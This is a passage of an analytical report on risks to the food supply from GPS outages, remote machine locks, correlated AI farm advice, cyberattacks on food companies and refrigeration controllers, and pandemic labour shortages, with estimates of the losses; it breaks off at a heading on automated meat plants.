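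The top of the range is implausible. It is based on 18,040 Illinois farms each falling 84.8 acres behind, or 1.5 million acres in total, in four hours. Yet Illinois farmers planted only about 1.1 million acres in that whole week, when the share of the state's corn in the ground rose from 32% to 42%. Even the low case implies that the state lost about 380,000 acres of planting in those four hours, over a third of the week's total. The real loss was probably near the bottom of the range or below it.

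The United States harvested about 14.9 billion bushels of corn in 2024, so the estimates equal 0.1% to 2.8% of the crop. A four-hour failure did only minor harm to the food supply, even during planting. The storm is weaker evidence about the effects of a failure lasting several weeks, because farmers could wait out a short one and catch up later in May. Farmers also have little experience of storms at planting time, because from 2000 onward storms of roughly this strength have occurred on only six days in the main corn-planting weeks. Four of those days were in 2005, when fewer than 20% of planted acres had automated guidance, and the other two were during the Gannon Storm.

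### Jamming and lost corrections

Another strong storm in November 2025 caused positioning errors of more than 10 m in places, according to RNT Foundation's *November 2025 geomagnetic superstorm 30 ft GPS errors (farming impacts)*. The foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, wonders whether precision farming is the most vulnerable use of satellite positioning, because it sees more press reports of trouble on farms than in other industries. It also lists a report of GPS disruption among Finnish farmers and foresters.

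Jamming has become common around the Baltic Sea. Sweden's transport agency had registered 733 cases of interference with aircraft navigation in 2025 by late August, compared with 55 in all of 2023. These figures overstate the danger to farms, because an aircraft at cruising height is in direct line of sight of transmitters hundreds of kilometres away. Hills and the curve of the Earth shield a tractor from most of them. A jammer near the farm could still disrupt the tractor's positioning, since satellite signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground.

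A correction signal can also fail while the positioning satellites work normally. In April 2023, a fault on a communications satellite run by the British company Inmarsat cut off corrections to tractors in Australia and New Zealand while many Australian grain growers were sowing. Different brands of equipment relied on the same satellite, so switching brands would not necessarily have protected a farm.

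### Locked machines and repair software

Many new farm machines carry a modem that reports their location and condition to the maker or dealer and can also receive commands. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, CNN reported. They moved some to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away, where they found that the combine harvesters had been locked remotely and would not start. CNN's account came from an unnamed local businessman.

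Here the lock worked against thieves, but a command sent by mistake or by an intruder could stop machines that their rightful owners need. Losing contact with the maker's server is less dangerous, because an ordinary tractor can drive and plough without a data link. It may lose functions that need a live connection, such as positioning corrections sent over the mobile network.

Farmers can also depend on a manufacturer's software for repairs. A modern tractor contains many electronic parts, and a replacement may not work until software pairs it with the machine. According to a lawsuit that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several states filed in January 2025, Deere makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment, and it used to supply this software only to its authorised dealers. A farmer with a failed sensor therefore often had to wait for a dealer's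 technician. After a disaster that damaged machines across a region, that wait could outlast the planting season.

Deere agreed to settle the case in July 2026. For ten years, it must offer farmers and independent repairers the same tools it gives its dealers, on "fair and reasonable terms". These include tools to clear fault codes, pair new parts and restart a machine that has shut down because of an emissions fault. The order becomes legally binding when a district judge signs it. *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reports that the deal pleased repair advocates but raised questions about why the government had not gone to trial. Deere had made similar promises before, in voluntary agreements with few or no means of enforcement, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*.

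Farmers brought a separate class action, which Deere has agreed to settle for $99 million. The deadline for objections was 4 December 2026, and the court will hold a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Under the settlement, Deere's repair tool must be able to diagnose and reprogram machines offline by 31 December 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *In re*, a summary of the case. In a long disruption, this requirement may matter more than the money. Farmers get the tool through a licence or subscription, so the offline mode will mainly help those who have set it up before the internet fails, and they will still need spare parts.

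Failures in general office software can also disrupt food businesses. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Checkouts failed in Australian supermarkets, and the coffee chain Starbucks lost its mobile ordering. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers one by one. This was a common-cause failure, because a single shared product disrupted businesses that otherwise had little in common. It caused no food shortage, because it damaged no food and many shops could use other tills or quickly restore their systems.

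### When many farms follow the same advice

Farm software can also do damage when it is running normally, if it gives many farms the same bad advice. Suppose that mistakes in sowing, feeding or spraying make each farm's yield vary with a standard deviation of σ, and that the correlation between any two farms' mistakes is r. The standard deviation of the average yield across n farms is then

s = σ√(r + (1 − r)/n)

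With σ at 10% and 10,000 farms, s is only 0.1% if the farms' mistakes are independent, because they almost cancel out. If r is 0.2, s is about 4.5%, and adding more farms barely reduces it. The advice could therefore be better on average than what farmers used before and still make a bad regional harvest more likely.

*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways for such shared mistakes to arise. A system learns from data that cover some farms much better than others, usually with poor farmers covered least. A company may then sell the system in places unlike those where it was trained. As the climate changes, old data also become less reliable, even for farms the system once suited. For farm advice, these are mostly scenarios, though the paper mentions real controversies over forest-monitoring models used outside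 their original setting. It also gives an observed case of farmers misusing correct information. Many used precision equipment to apply more nitrogen fertiliser in the hope of higher yields, although the equipment was meant to help them use less.

Galaz and colleagues argue, citing Perrow's theory of normal accidents, that connecting farms to each other and to remote services lets a local failure spread. They also expect automation to be most profitable on large farms, which would encourage bigger, more uniform fields with less variety to help them withstand a drought or a new pest. Industrial farming has already simplified landscapes in this way. That AI will speed this up is still a conjecture, and they acknowledge that it will be hard to test because many other things affect how people use land.

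Other researchers argue that a few AI systems could influence huge areas of cropland, because large commercial farms adopt AI first and their tools rest on a small number of machine-learning platforms. This land is often planted with genetically identical crops, so a model error or a badly calibrated sensor could over-fertilise the same crop across a region, damage the soil and cause widespread crop failure. Automated systems might also react to each other faster than people can step in, as trading programs have done in stock-market "flash crashes". The observed evidence for this argument consists of cyberattacks on food companies, while the regional crop failure and the farming flash crash are scenarios.

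The weakest part of the argument is the claim that shared platforms lead to shared mistakes. Two companies can build their models with the same programming toolkit and still give farmers different advice. A shared mistake is more likely if the companies use the same training data or the same trained model, or if one adviser dominates a region.

Farming has already had a disaster of this type that did not involve software. By 1970, most American corn carried the same genetic trait because nearly all seed companies used it to make hybrid seed cheaper to produce. This was a sensible choice in ordinary years, but the trait also made the plants susceptible to a new strain of leaf blight, and the country lost about 15% of its corn crop that year.

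Evidence since 2022 supports part of the concern. The Gannon Storm and the CrowdStrike failure each disrupted shared technology and stopped many businesses at the same time, but neither involved bad advice. More farmers now consult AI, though McKinsey's survey of farmers doesn't show how often they follow the same recommendation. There seems to be no documented case of shared software advice ruining a region's harvest.

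The damage from bad advice also depends on how soon farmers can notice and correct it. A farmer who sees yellowing leaves in June can still add fertiliser. If the software recommended the wrong variety or sowing date, the mistake may not show until it is too late to replant, and farmers across the region would find out at about the same time.

### Farming without guidance

Most field work doesn't need satellite positioning. A driver can see where the plough has been, a combine harvester can follow the edge of the standing crop, and a sprayer can follow the wheel tracks left at sowing. The United States grew plenty of corn in 2001, when only 5.3% of its corn acres had automated guidance.

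If the driver of the 40-foot planter steered by eye, drove a fifth slower and overlapped passes by 5% of the planter's width, the planter would cover 16.1 acres an hour instead of 21.2 and waste some seed, fuel and fertiliser. After a four-hour outage, the farm would be about 20 acres behind, compared with 85 if the planter had stopped. Some farmers can also switch to a less vulnerable correction signal. Drovers' *Will Geomagnetic Storm Watch Slow Down Farmers in the Field?* quotes an adviser who suggests that others have an early dinner or see a film while they wait, which is sensible if the outage lasts only a few hours.

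Manual steering is harder with newer planters. Older planters had row markers, arms that scratched a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. Satellite guidance made these unnecessary, so manufacturers could build much wider planters, some with 48 rows across 120 feet. In *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers*, Griffin says that planters without markers have become so large that farmers can't operate them when GPS fails. A farm that loses guidance has already replaced the equipment that made manual planting practical, so Griffin and colleagues reject the assumption that it returns to its earlier efficiency.

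Some crops need more precision than others. Wheat and rice plants can fill gaps between uneven rows by growing extra shoots. Peanuts grow underground, so the digger must follow the planted rows closely. Griffin and colleagues cite an 11% loss of yield when drivers steered it by hand. Sugar beet growers rely on the positions recorded at planting to spray accurately along the rows.

Manual steering is not a practical fallback for tractors without a cab, such as the AgBot from the Dutch company AgXeed, or for small field robots. Someone with a remote control can move such a machine onto a trailer, but steering it that way through a whole planting season would be very slow. The Danish FarmDroid robot records where it drops each seed so that it can weed around the plants before they are visible. If it loses precise positioning, it can't locate the seeds, and people have to weed with hoes or other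 machinery. Such machines are still so rare that losing them would hardly affect the food supply. The risk will grow if farms replace their ordinary tractors with them and sell the old ones.

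## Cyberattacks on food companies and on equipment they share

An attacker can choose the target and the time, whereas a solar storm disrupts whichever farms happen to be planting. Some cyberattacks threaten the food supply because the victim handles a large share of one food. Criminals attacked one such company, the meat company JBS, in 2021. Other attacks exploit a weakness in equipment that many businesses own. In October and November 2026, attackers spoiled food in hundreds of shops that belonged to competing chains but used the same few makes of refrigeration controller.

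### JBS and the price of beef

Most attacks that stop food companies use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. The criminals usually get into office computers, and the controllers on the factory floor may be untouched. Production can stop anyway, because a meat plant that has lost its orders, labels and traceability records can't ship what it makes. Companies also shut down working systems to keep the ransomware from spreading.

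JBS, the world's largest meat processor, discovered a cyberattack on Sunday 30 May 2021. The attack crippled plants that produce nearly a quarter of US beef, according to D'Agostino (2022). JBS closed its American beef plants on Tuesday 1 June, after a public holiday, and had all its plants running again by Thursday 3 June. The company estimated that it lost less than one day's production. It paid the attackers $11 million in bitcoin, although most of its plants were running by then.

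The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that American packers slaughtered 94,000 cattle on that Tuesday, 22% fewer than a week earlier. This had little effect on shoppers. Packers could slaughter the remaining cattle in an extra shift on Saturday, so the stoppage delayed most of the beef and destroyed very little.

The US Government Accountability Office has said that meat prices rose by 25% after the attack, but market data don't support this as an effect of the attack. Wholesale prices for the main grades of beef rose by a little over 1% on the Tuesday, according to USDA. The official retail price index for beef rose by 4.5% in June, but it had also risen in May. Wholesale beef prices had been rising since March, as restaurants reopened and packing plants struggled to find workers, and by July they were lower than before the attack. The increase is about 25% only if it is measured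 from well before the attack.

A longer stoppage could have caused a real shortage. Suppose a company that supplies a share s of some food stops completely, and each of its competitors can raise output by a fraction u. The daily shortfall, as a share of normal supply, is then

s − u(1 − s)

With s at 25% and u at 10%, the shortfall is 17.5%. American cold stores held about 400 million pounds of beef in the spring of 2021, or a little over five days' production, which would cover that shortfall for about 30 days. This estimate is probably optimistic, because most frozen beef is trimmings for burgers, so steaks would run out sooner, and shoppers who heard about the attack might fill their freezers. But it still shows why losing JBS for three days made so little difference.

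### Feed, wholesalers and shops

Live cattle can wait longer for a packing plant than for feed, and many livestock farms keep only several days' feed in their bins. In September 2021, criminals demanded $5.9 million from NEW Cooperative, an Iowa grain cooperative whose computers manage the feeding schedules of millions of chickens, pigs and cows, D'Agostino reports. The cooperative took its systems offline for days, just as harvest was beginning, but it found other ways to take in grain and send out feed, and shoppers noticed no effect.

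In leaked messages to the criminals, the cooperative said that 40% of US grain production ran on its software and that 11 million animals depended on it for feed. It had a reason to give the largest figures it could, because the gang claimed to spare critical infrastructure. The FBI later counted six grain cooperatives hit by ransomware during that harvest. It warned that criminals were timing attacks for planting and harvest, when delays are expensive and victims are more willing to pay.

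An attack on a wholesaler is more visible to shoppers. UNFI supplies more than 30,000 American shops and is the main distributor for the supermarket chain Whole Foods. On 5 June 2025, UNFI found intruders in its network and shut the network down, which stopped electronic ordering and disrupted deliveries. Whole Foods and many smaller shops had gaps on their shelves. UNFI restored its ordering and invoicing systems about three weeks later, and estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales.

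UNFI normally sells about $88 million of goods a day, so it lost four or five days' sales. If all that loss fell within the three weeks, the company still delivered roughly four-fifths of its usual volume, using manual workarounds and the systems that still worked. Shoppers lost less than this, because some shops bought from other wholesalers.

The British Co-op, which runs about 2,300 food shops, shut down part of its computer systems at the end of April 2025 to contain an attack. Deliveries fell, and some shelves were bare for at least two weeks. The attack cost the Co-op £206 million in revenue and £80 million in profit, according to *Tens of thousands of UK fridges secured from hackers in secret drive* (Ingham, 2026). The lost revenue equals about ten days of its food sales.

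A company's national market share can understate how much a community depends on it. The Co-op sells only about 5% of Britain's groceries, and in most towns its customers could walk to another supermarket, but on some Scottish islands it runs the only sizeable shop. While recovering from the cyberattack, it sent double or triple deliveries to 32 remote shops.

In July 2026, a ransomware attack led Coca-Cola to suspend production at the US plants of Fairlife, its dairy business (Jones, 2026, *Ransomware attack forces Coca-Cola to suspend US production at dairy unit*). Coca-Cola announced the attack on 16 July, while still working out its extent, and said the products remained safe. Fairlife's ultra-filtered milk and protein shakes keep far longer than ordinary milk, so shops had time before their stock ran out, and customers could buy other brands. Fairlife's suppliers had less time because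 their raw milk had to go to another dairy within days.

### What the incident counts miss

Food and Ag-ISAC recorded 295 ransomware incidents in food and agriculture in 2025, 29% more than in 2024. It recorded 227 from January to July 2026, 62% more than in the same months of 2025. Most of this increase came before 2026. Monthly incidents fell to 10 in July 2025, then climbed to 80 in December. They averaged 31 a month over the last five months of 2025 and 32 a month over the first seven months of 2026, so the average pace stayed roughly level.

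About 5% of the ransomware attacks in the tally hit food companies. Most of these attacks were opportunistic. Criminals scan for exposed computers or buy stolen access, and attack whichever organisations they find this way. One group, Qilin, accounted for 47 of the 227 attacks on food companies.

Ransomware totals are a poor measure of lost food because an attack on JBS counts the same as one on a small bakery or one that only exposes staff records. The totals also rely partly on the victims that criminals choose to name online, so they can miss a company that paid quickly and kept quiet. They leave out sabotage that involves no ransomware, such as the October 2026 attack on French supermarkets, which damaged food at about 700 sites.

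### The refrigeration attacks of October 2026

In 2022 Asaf Tzachor, who studies the risks of AI in farming, told D'Agostino that some 50 cyberattacks on food manufacturers, processors and packagers over two years had caused no catastrophe. He thought this might be because people had not yet given machines much control over farms. Supermarkets, however, had long used controllers to run their freezers.

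On the night of Sunday 11 October 2026, attackers got into refrigeration controllers at about 700 large food shops in France and set the defrost temperatures very high. A lot of food spoiled, and fires started in at least 15 cases. The main official account is *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), published on 9 November by the Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber, which brings together France's cybersecurity agency, military cyber command and intelligence services.

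Ice builds up on freezer coils and blocks airflow, so controllers regularly warm the coils for a short time to defrost them. The attackers misused this function to heat the food. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (Hale, 2026) reports temperatures of up to 50°C. A full freezer can keep food frozen through a two-day power cut, but here the heating thawed it overnight. *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) describes staff throwing boxes of spoiled meat and melted ice cream into large waste containers.

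The victims included shops belonging to Casino, Leclerc, Coopérative U, Metro, Carrefour and Intermarché. The French report also lists several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and cooperative food factories. A shopper who found empty freezers at one supermarket could therefore find them at a competitor too, which rarely happens when ransomware stops a single chain.

The Danish manufacturer Danfoss confirmed that attackers had targeted its controllers, and Kovacs (2026), in *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*, reports that they also hit two other brands. The common cause was at least partly the habit of leaving old controllers connected to the open internet, so a chain could have bought from a different manufacturer and still been exposed.

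Danfoss said most of its affected controllers were either old models that no longer received security updates or newer ones running outdated software, according to Poireault (2026), in *France*. The company had published fixes for the newer model in 2025. Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an investigation by a French security company, also blames unpatched controllers. Investigators also suspected default passwords, but by early November they had not established how the attackers got in, according to IntelFusions' *Over 5,000 fridge systems still exposed after store attacks* (2026). A fact sheet from US agencies lists similar causes in general terms: internet access, unpatched software and weak configuration.

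### Who was responsible

France attributed the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Its public evidence is that the attackers used the same infrastructure to probe industrial equipment at small energy and water plants, with methods the unit had used since at least April. They also used a search tool the unit favours and left traces of Farsi, and a news outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October. The unit had already shown an interest in such targets in March and April 2026 by claiming a sabotage campaign that reached refrigeration equipment in Israel.

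Some of this evidence is weak by itself. Anyone can use a search tool, and an attacker could leave Farsi text behind to mislead investigators. The shared infrastructure is harder to dismiss, and intelligence services may have more evidence they don't want to publish. Ingham reports that Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusation. Two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility on 3 November, but IntelFusions reports that Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes their claim as unverified.

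The attacker's motive affects how quickly a victim can recover. A ransomware gang profits when its victims can pay, and it usually has a decryption key to sell them. An attacker who wants to cause damage has no reason to help and may attack again after shops have restocked. The French report links the same operation to attacks on equipment at small hydroelectric plants. Those attacks had moderate effects.

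### How quickly operators disconnected

Censys, an American company that scans the internet for connected devices, measured how fast operators reacted. It found 1,825 exposed Danfoss control panels in France on 11 October, 1,781 the next day and 537 on 14 October, Poireault reports. The number fell by 71% in three days. Operators were unplugging the panels rather than updating them. Updates would have raised the proportion of panels with current software, but old and new versions disappeared at about the same rate.

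Operators elsewhere did much less. Of the 2,991 panels that Censys found worldwide on 11 October, 1,166 were outside France, and that number fell by only 17%, to 966. In Belgium, 76% of the exposed panels ran software without the latest fixes, slightly more than in France. Three weeks later, attackers spoiled food in Belgian shops.

Other counts of exposed equipment vary widely. *12,976 Refrigeration Controls Found Exposed Online in 99 Countries* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a figure from the security company Forescout. Unit 42 found just over 5,000 devices on 5 and 6 November, but it counted only devices from brands that French authorities had named.

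Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* (2026) finds that counts of exposed refrigeration systems are inflated, partly by honeypots, which are decoys that researchers use to study attackers. Flare's *427 or 4 Devices?* shows how large such errors can be. Its researchers searched for exposed industrial equipment of all kinds in Britain and removed 466 hosts that were not what they appeared to be, nearly half the total, which left 564. The result also depended heavily on the search query.

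Inflation from decoys matters less for the French decline, because security researchers have no reason to unplug decoys after an attack and may well add more. If 100 of the 1,825 panels were decoys that stayed online, real panels fell from 1,725 to 437, a drop of 75%. The number of devices in Unit 42's separate scans, which covered more than one brand, also fell, from 1,853 in the first half of October to 558 in the second half and 316 in early November. An exposed controller may still have up-to-date software and a strong password, so none of these figures is a count of shops that attackers could have harmed.

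### The second wave

In the early hours of Monday 2 November, attackers again raised the temperatures in shops' freezers, this time in many countries at once. They had again chosen the night between a Sunday and a Monday. The sources disagree about how far the attack spread:

| Published | Source | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Austin | 6 named |
| 5 November | Hale | at least 7 |
| 6 November | IntelFusions | at least 10 besides France |
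| 9 November | Martin | at least 11 |
| 10 November | Sekoia | around 12 |

*European Refrigerator Controller Redux* (Austin, 2026), written on the day of the attacks, listed victims in Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Hale added Finland. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) included British meat suppliers and three sites of France's national blood service among the victims. The country counts differ mostly because victims kept coming forward after the earlier reports and because some counts exclude France, so the total is ten countries without France or 11 with it.

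The attacks affected more countries but fewer establishments. Satter and Stargardter put the total at more than 100, about a seventh of the October number. The National's *European supermarkets hit by freezer hacks* (2026) reports that staff at an ICA supermarket in Sjöbo, Sweden, emptied the freezers after attackers had raised the temperature to 50°C. A photograph in Harding's *UK cyber chief warns 'upgrade your tech defences' after supermarket hacks* (2026) shows signs at a SuperValu in Dublin telling customers that some chilled and frozen products were unavailable. A Belgian shop had empty refrigerated shelves.

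Sekoia reports that the attackers set cold rooms at the French blood service to 110°C, but staff intervened. Employees moved some of the blood to other cold stores, and Unit 42 found no evidence that any had spoiled. People can save the contents of a cold room if they are there early enough and have somewhere else to put them. A supermarket that finds all its freezers warm on a Monday morning will usually be too late and have no other cold storage for the food.

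The French report attributes only the October attack to Iran, because it doesn't cover the November wave. Sekoia found the same method and effects in both, which suggests the same attackers, but others could have copied the October attack, which had been in the news for three weeks. Attempts continued afterwards. *Researchers continue to find serious vulnerabilities in internet connected refrigerators* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 13 November that researchers had disclosed 14 more flaws in Copeland and Dixell controllers, and that attackers were already exploiting at least two.

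### A near miss in Britain

British shops seemed to have been lucky, because the country's refrigeration industry relies on different devices. In late October, however, staff at the refrigeration consultancy Omega Solutions found a serious weakness in those devices too, which the security company Pen Test Partners confirmed. *UK agencies coordinate secret operation to secure refrigeration devices* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, attributes the problem to a weak password in temperature controllers made by the British company Resource Data Management. *Titusenvis av kjøledisker sikret i hemmelig britisk operasjon* (Valle, 2026) also describes it as a password weakness.

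The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, worked with the food and environment ministry and the food regulator to warn companies privately. Ingham reports that operators took thousands of controllers off the open internet. These controllers ran tens of thousands of fridges and freezers in supermarkets, warehouses, restaurants, petrol stations and stadiums. A worker at one large chain said staff had disconnected hundreds of devices a day for a week. B.T.'s *Storbritannien sikrer i skjul tusindvis af køleskabe mod cyberangreb* (2026) reports that the BBC delayed its story to reduce the risk that attackers would use the flaw. The BBC published the story on 20 November.

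Some staff had to pull out network cables and check temperatures by hand. This is easy to set up, because a freezer can stay cold without an internet connection and anyone can read a thermometer. But it takes time on every shift, and if nobody is in the building, a fault that would have set off a remote alarm can go unnoticed until morning.

The BBC reported that the flaw could have caused worse damage in Britain than elsewhere in Europe, which is plausible because it affected warehouses. A shop that loses its frozen food can get more from the warehouse the next day, but a warehouse that loses its stock affects all the shops it supplies. Britain relies on relatively few large cold stores. Nobody knows how many of them had vulnerable controllers, or whether an attacker would have found the weakness.

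The case also complicates the argument for buying different brands. The October attack had little effect on Britain because it used different equipment. But many British companies had bought from the same local maker, so they shared a different weakness. Variety between countries limits how far one attack can spread, but the risk of a shortage within a country depends on how much the equipment varies among its own shops and warehouses.

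### What a nationwide shortage would require

France's foreign ministry estimated that the October attacks spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros, Ingham reports. That figure may be based on early guesses, since Satter and Stargardter attribute a similar one to a single supermarket owner. French households spend roughly €500 million a day on food to eat at home, so even €50 million of spoiled food would be a tenth of one day's purchases. The loss would average about €71,000 per site, which is a lot for an independent shop owner. The attacks hit fewer than one in ten of France's supermarkets, and nobody went hungry because of them.

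The value of spoiled food is a poor guide to how much food customers go without. Suppose a shop sells a tonne of chilled and frozen food a day and keeps four tonnes in its cabinets. An attack spoils all four tonnes, but the shop resets the controllers and receives a normal delivery the next day. Its customers go without only one tonne, although the shelves may look thin for a while. If the cabinets stay out of action for two weeks, customers go without 14 tonnes, even though the attack spoiled the same amount of food.

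To cause a nationwide shortage, attackers would therefore have to reach most of the country's shops, or the warehouses and factories that supply them, and keep equipment out of use for a long time. In the 2026 attacks, attackers mostly changed settings, which staff could change back, but the fires were an exception. If fires broke out at the same rate in an attack on 10,000 shops, at least 200 shops would have fires, and many of them would need new equipment.

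Repair capacity would then limit the recovery. For illustration, if a country had 1,000 refrigeration technicians free and each could restore three shops a day, restoring 10,000 shops would take a little over three days. If each shop needed a full day's work, it would take ten, or longer if new controllers had to come from abroad. An attack that damages equipment could therefore be much worse than one that spoils stock.

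A cyberattack could make chilled food scarce for a fortnight without anyone starving, because people would still have bread, pasta, tinned food and whatever was in their freezers. People who depend on particular products, such as infant formula that must be kept cold or food for special diets, would be at greater risk. The shortage would become dangerous only if the attack also stopped the supply of dry food, for instance by disabling the ordering and warehouse systems of several large grocery companies for weeks. UNFI's experience suggests that a company can still ship most of its goods during such an outage, but UNFI was the only large wholesaler down at the time. If several were down, they would compete for the same outside experts, spare lorries and temporary staff.

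In the incidents so far, operators recovered within days or weeks, and competitors, surviving stocks and manual work covered most of the shortfall. However, electricity, fuel and telephones were available each time. A cyberattack that also caused a long power cut would remove most of these options.

### Attacks with the help of AI

The French report doesn't mention any use of AI in the refrigeration attacks, and the attackers didn't need it to find old controllers on the open internet. But British and American agencies reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks over the same months. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said the attackers used familiar methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have prevented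 nearly all of the attacks. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, called the refrigeration attacks "just the foothills", according to The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026). He said that many companies had done "tech on the cheap", and his agency expects AI to help attackers find old flaws at scale. Food businesses are particularly exposed because they keep equipment for so long. A controller that nobody has examined for 15 years was fairly safe when examining it took a skilled person weeks, but it is much less safe once software can examine every model on the market.

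Food and Ag-ISAC reports that attackers can now write working code to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in hours instead of days. Researchers are also disclosing more flaws, with about 66,000 expected in 2026, up from roughly 48,000 in 2025. Attackers exploited only about 1% of the 2025 flaws, so a food company has little to gain from trying to fix every one. It often can't, because a processing line may not be able to stop for an update during harvest.

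Even a quick response takes longer than those hours. French operators took three days to disconnect most of their exposed controllers after an attack that made the national news, and the British operation took weeks. Defenders, too, can use AI to pick out unusual activity among thousands of alerts and find connected devices missing from a company's inventory, but someone may still have to drive to the shop and unplug the controller.

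AI makes a nationwide attack on shared equipment more likely, mainly because attackers could find weaknesses in several makes at once. That would weaken the protection Britain had in October, when its shops used different devices from those in France. AI's effect on the length of an outage is less clear. Persistent attacks could force companies to keep systems offline for longer and could exhaust the people who repair them, but faster attacks don't make a freezer harder to reset. A shop that has already disconnected its controllers, and whose staff know how to run the freezers without them, is much less exposed to either problem.

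## Pandemics that keep workers away

A pandemic leaves machines intact but takes away some of the people who run, supply and repair them. Some workers are ill, some are caring for relatives, and others stay at home because a colleague tested positive or they are afraid. Border closures keep out seasonal workers and delay lorry drivers. Precautions can reduce output even when everyone turns up. According to *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Welfare of Animals in Australia*, measures to keep shifts and workers apart cut meat-processing capacity in the state of Victoria by 34% during its second wave of infections in 2020.

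### How one absence can stop a line

On a slaughter line, carcasses hang from a moving chain and each worker makes one or two cuts. If nobody removes the guts, the carcass can't go on to the saw or the chiller, so the line stops even if every other post has a worker. A supervisor can slow the chain and ask one person to do two jobs, but only if that person knows both. In the United States, a government inspector must also examine the carcasses, so a fully staffed plant may still be unable to run if no inspector is available.

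One driver with a combine harvester can bring in wheat for thousands of people, but asparagus and strawberries need many pickers within days of ripening. Germany barred seasonal farm workers in late March 2020, just before the main asparagus harvest, and about a week later agreed to admit 80,000 of them in April and May. The United States relaxed its visa rules for farm workers and issued slightly more seasonal farm visas that year than in 2019. Crop losses would probably have been much larger without these exceptions. Arizona State University's *America stress-tested its food system, and it mostly held* reports that labour shortages still left some American crops unharvested and slowed washing and packing, but that the food system absorbed such shocks over a full year.

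Shops and depots can lose staff to isolation rules as well as illness. In one week of July 2021, the contact-tracing app for England and Wales sent isolation alerts to more than 600,000 people. The frozen-food chain Iceland closed some shops because over 1,000 of its staff were away. The government soon let workers at several hundred food depots and factories take daily tests instead of isolating.

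### What COVID-19 did to meat production

Meat plants were especially vulnerable in 2020 because their staff work close together on long shifts and often share cars and housing. *COVID-19 and the U.S. Meat and Poultry Supply Chains* (Vaiknoras, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) compared each week's slaughter with the same week of 2019 and found that American plants slaughtered 35% fewer cattle and 35% fewer pigs in the week ending 2 May 2020. The comparison can't separate the pandemic's effect from other market changes, and it may understate the drop for cattle, because slaughter had been 11% above the previous year's level in late March. In Canada, where two Alberta plants handle most of the beef, cattle slaughter fell by 54% between the first quarter and mid-May, according to *COVID-19 and the Canadian cattle/beef sector*. One of these plants closed after almost 900 employees caught the virus.

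Vaiknoras and colleagues report that 16,233 workers at 239 American meat plants had caught COVID-19 by 31 May 2020, and 86 had died. The plants also seem to have spread the virus to people living nearby. Research cited by Vaiknoras and colleagues found that large pork plants raised infection rates in their counties by 160%, beef plants by 110% and chicken plants by 20%.

Slaughter was back above 90% of its 2019 level by early June. Cooper, Breneman and colleagues (2023), in *Econometric assessment of the effects of COVID-19 outbreaks on U.S. meat production*, studied the slump using confidential daily records from individual plants. They measured output against each plant's physical capacity. Beef plants aim to leave about 5% of that capacity unused even in normal times.

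| | Cattle plants | Pig plants | Broiler plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused capacity, April–May 2020 | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| Unused capacity, April 2020–January 2022 | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| Days completely shut, April–May 2020 | 6% | 8% | 2% |

Complete shutdowns account for only about a quarter of the unused capacity at cattle plants in those two months, and two-fifths at pig plants. The rest came from plants that stayed open but ran below capacity. From about 10 July 2020, Cooper and colleagues no longer found a link between local infections and lost beef output, although later waves were larger. They attribute this mainly to changes such as masks, barriers and staggered shifts, though immunity from the first wave may have helped. A presidential order of 28 April to keep meat plants open had no measurable effect, probably because it couldn't supply healthy workers.

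The effects lasted longer on farms. Cattle feedlots needed until October to clear their backlog, and pig farmers changed their animals' diets to slow growth and killed some pigs they couldn't sell. The gap between the wholesale price of beef and what packers paid for the cattle peaked at $282 per hundredweight in May, compared with $10 to $15 at the start of the year. Shoppers paid more while farmers received less. Over all of 2020, however, the United States produced about as much beef as in 2019 and slightly more pork, because plants caught up and the delayed cattle were heavier.

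Cooper and colleagues found that larger beef and pork plants lost a bigger share of their capacity in the first months. Smaller plants could not make up for the loss because 14 plants slaughter 59% of American pigs, according to *COVID-19 Effects on Livestock Production*. Comparisons between states are less clear. *Beef Packing Resilience and Plant Size during COVID-19* (Azzam, 2025) reports that states with more medium-sized beef plants recovered best. *Size and vulnerability in meat packing* (Lusk, 2020) found almost no link between a state's total slaughter and how far that total fell, except among the smallest states. Records from individual plants are better evidence about plant size, because a state with many small plants can slaughter as many animals as a state with one huge plant.

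### Whether automated plants did better

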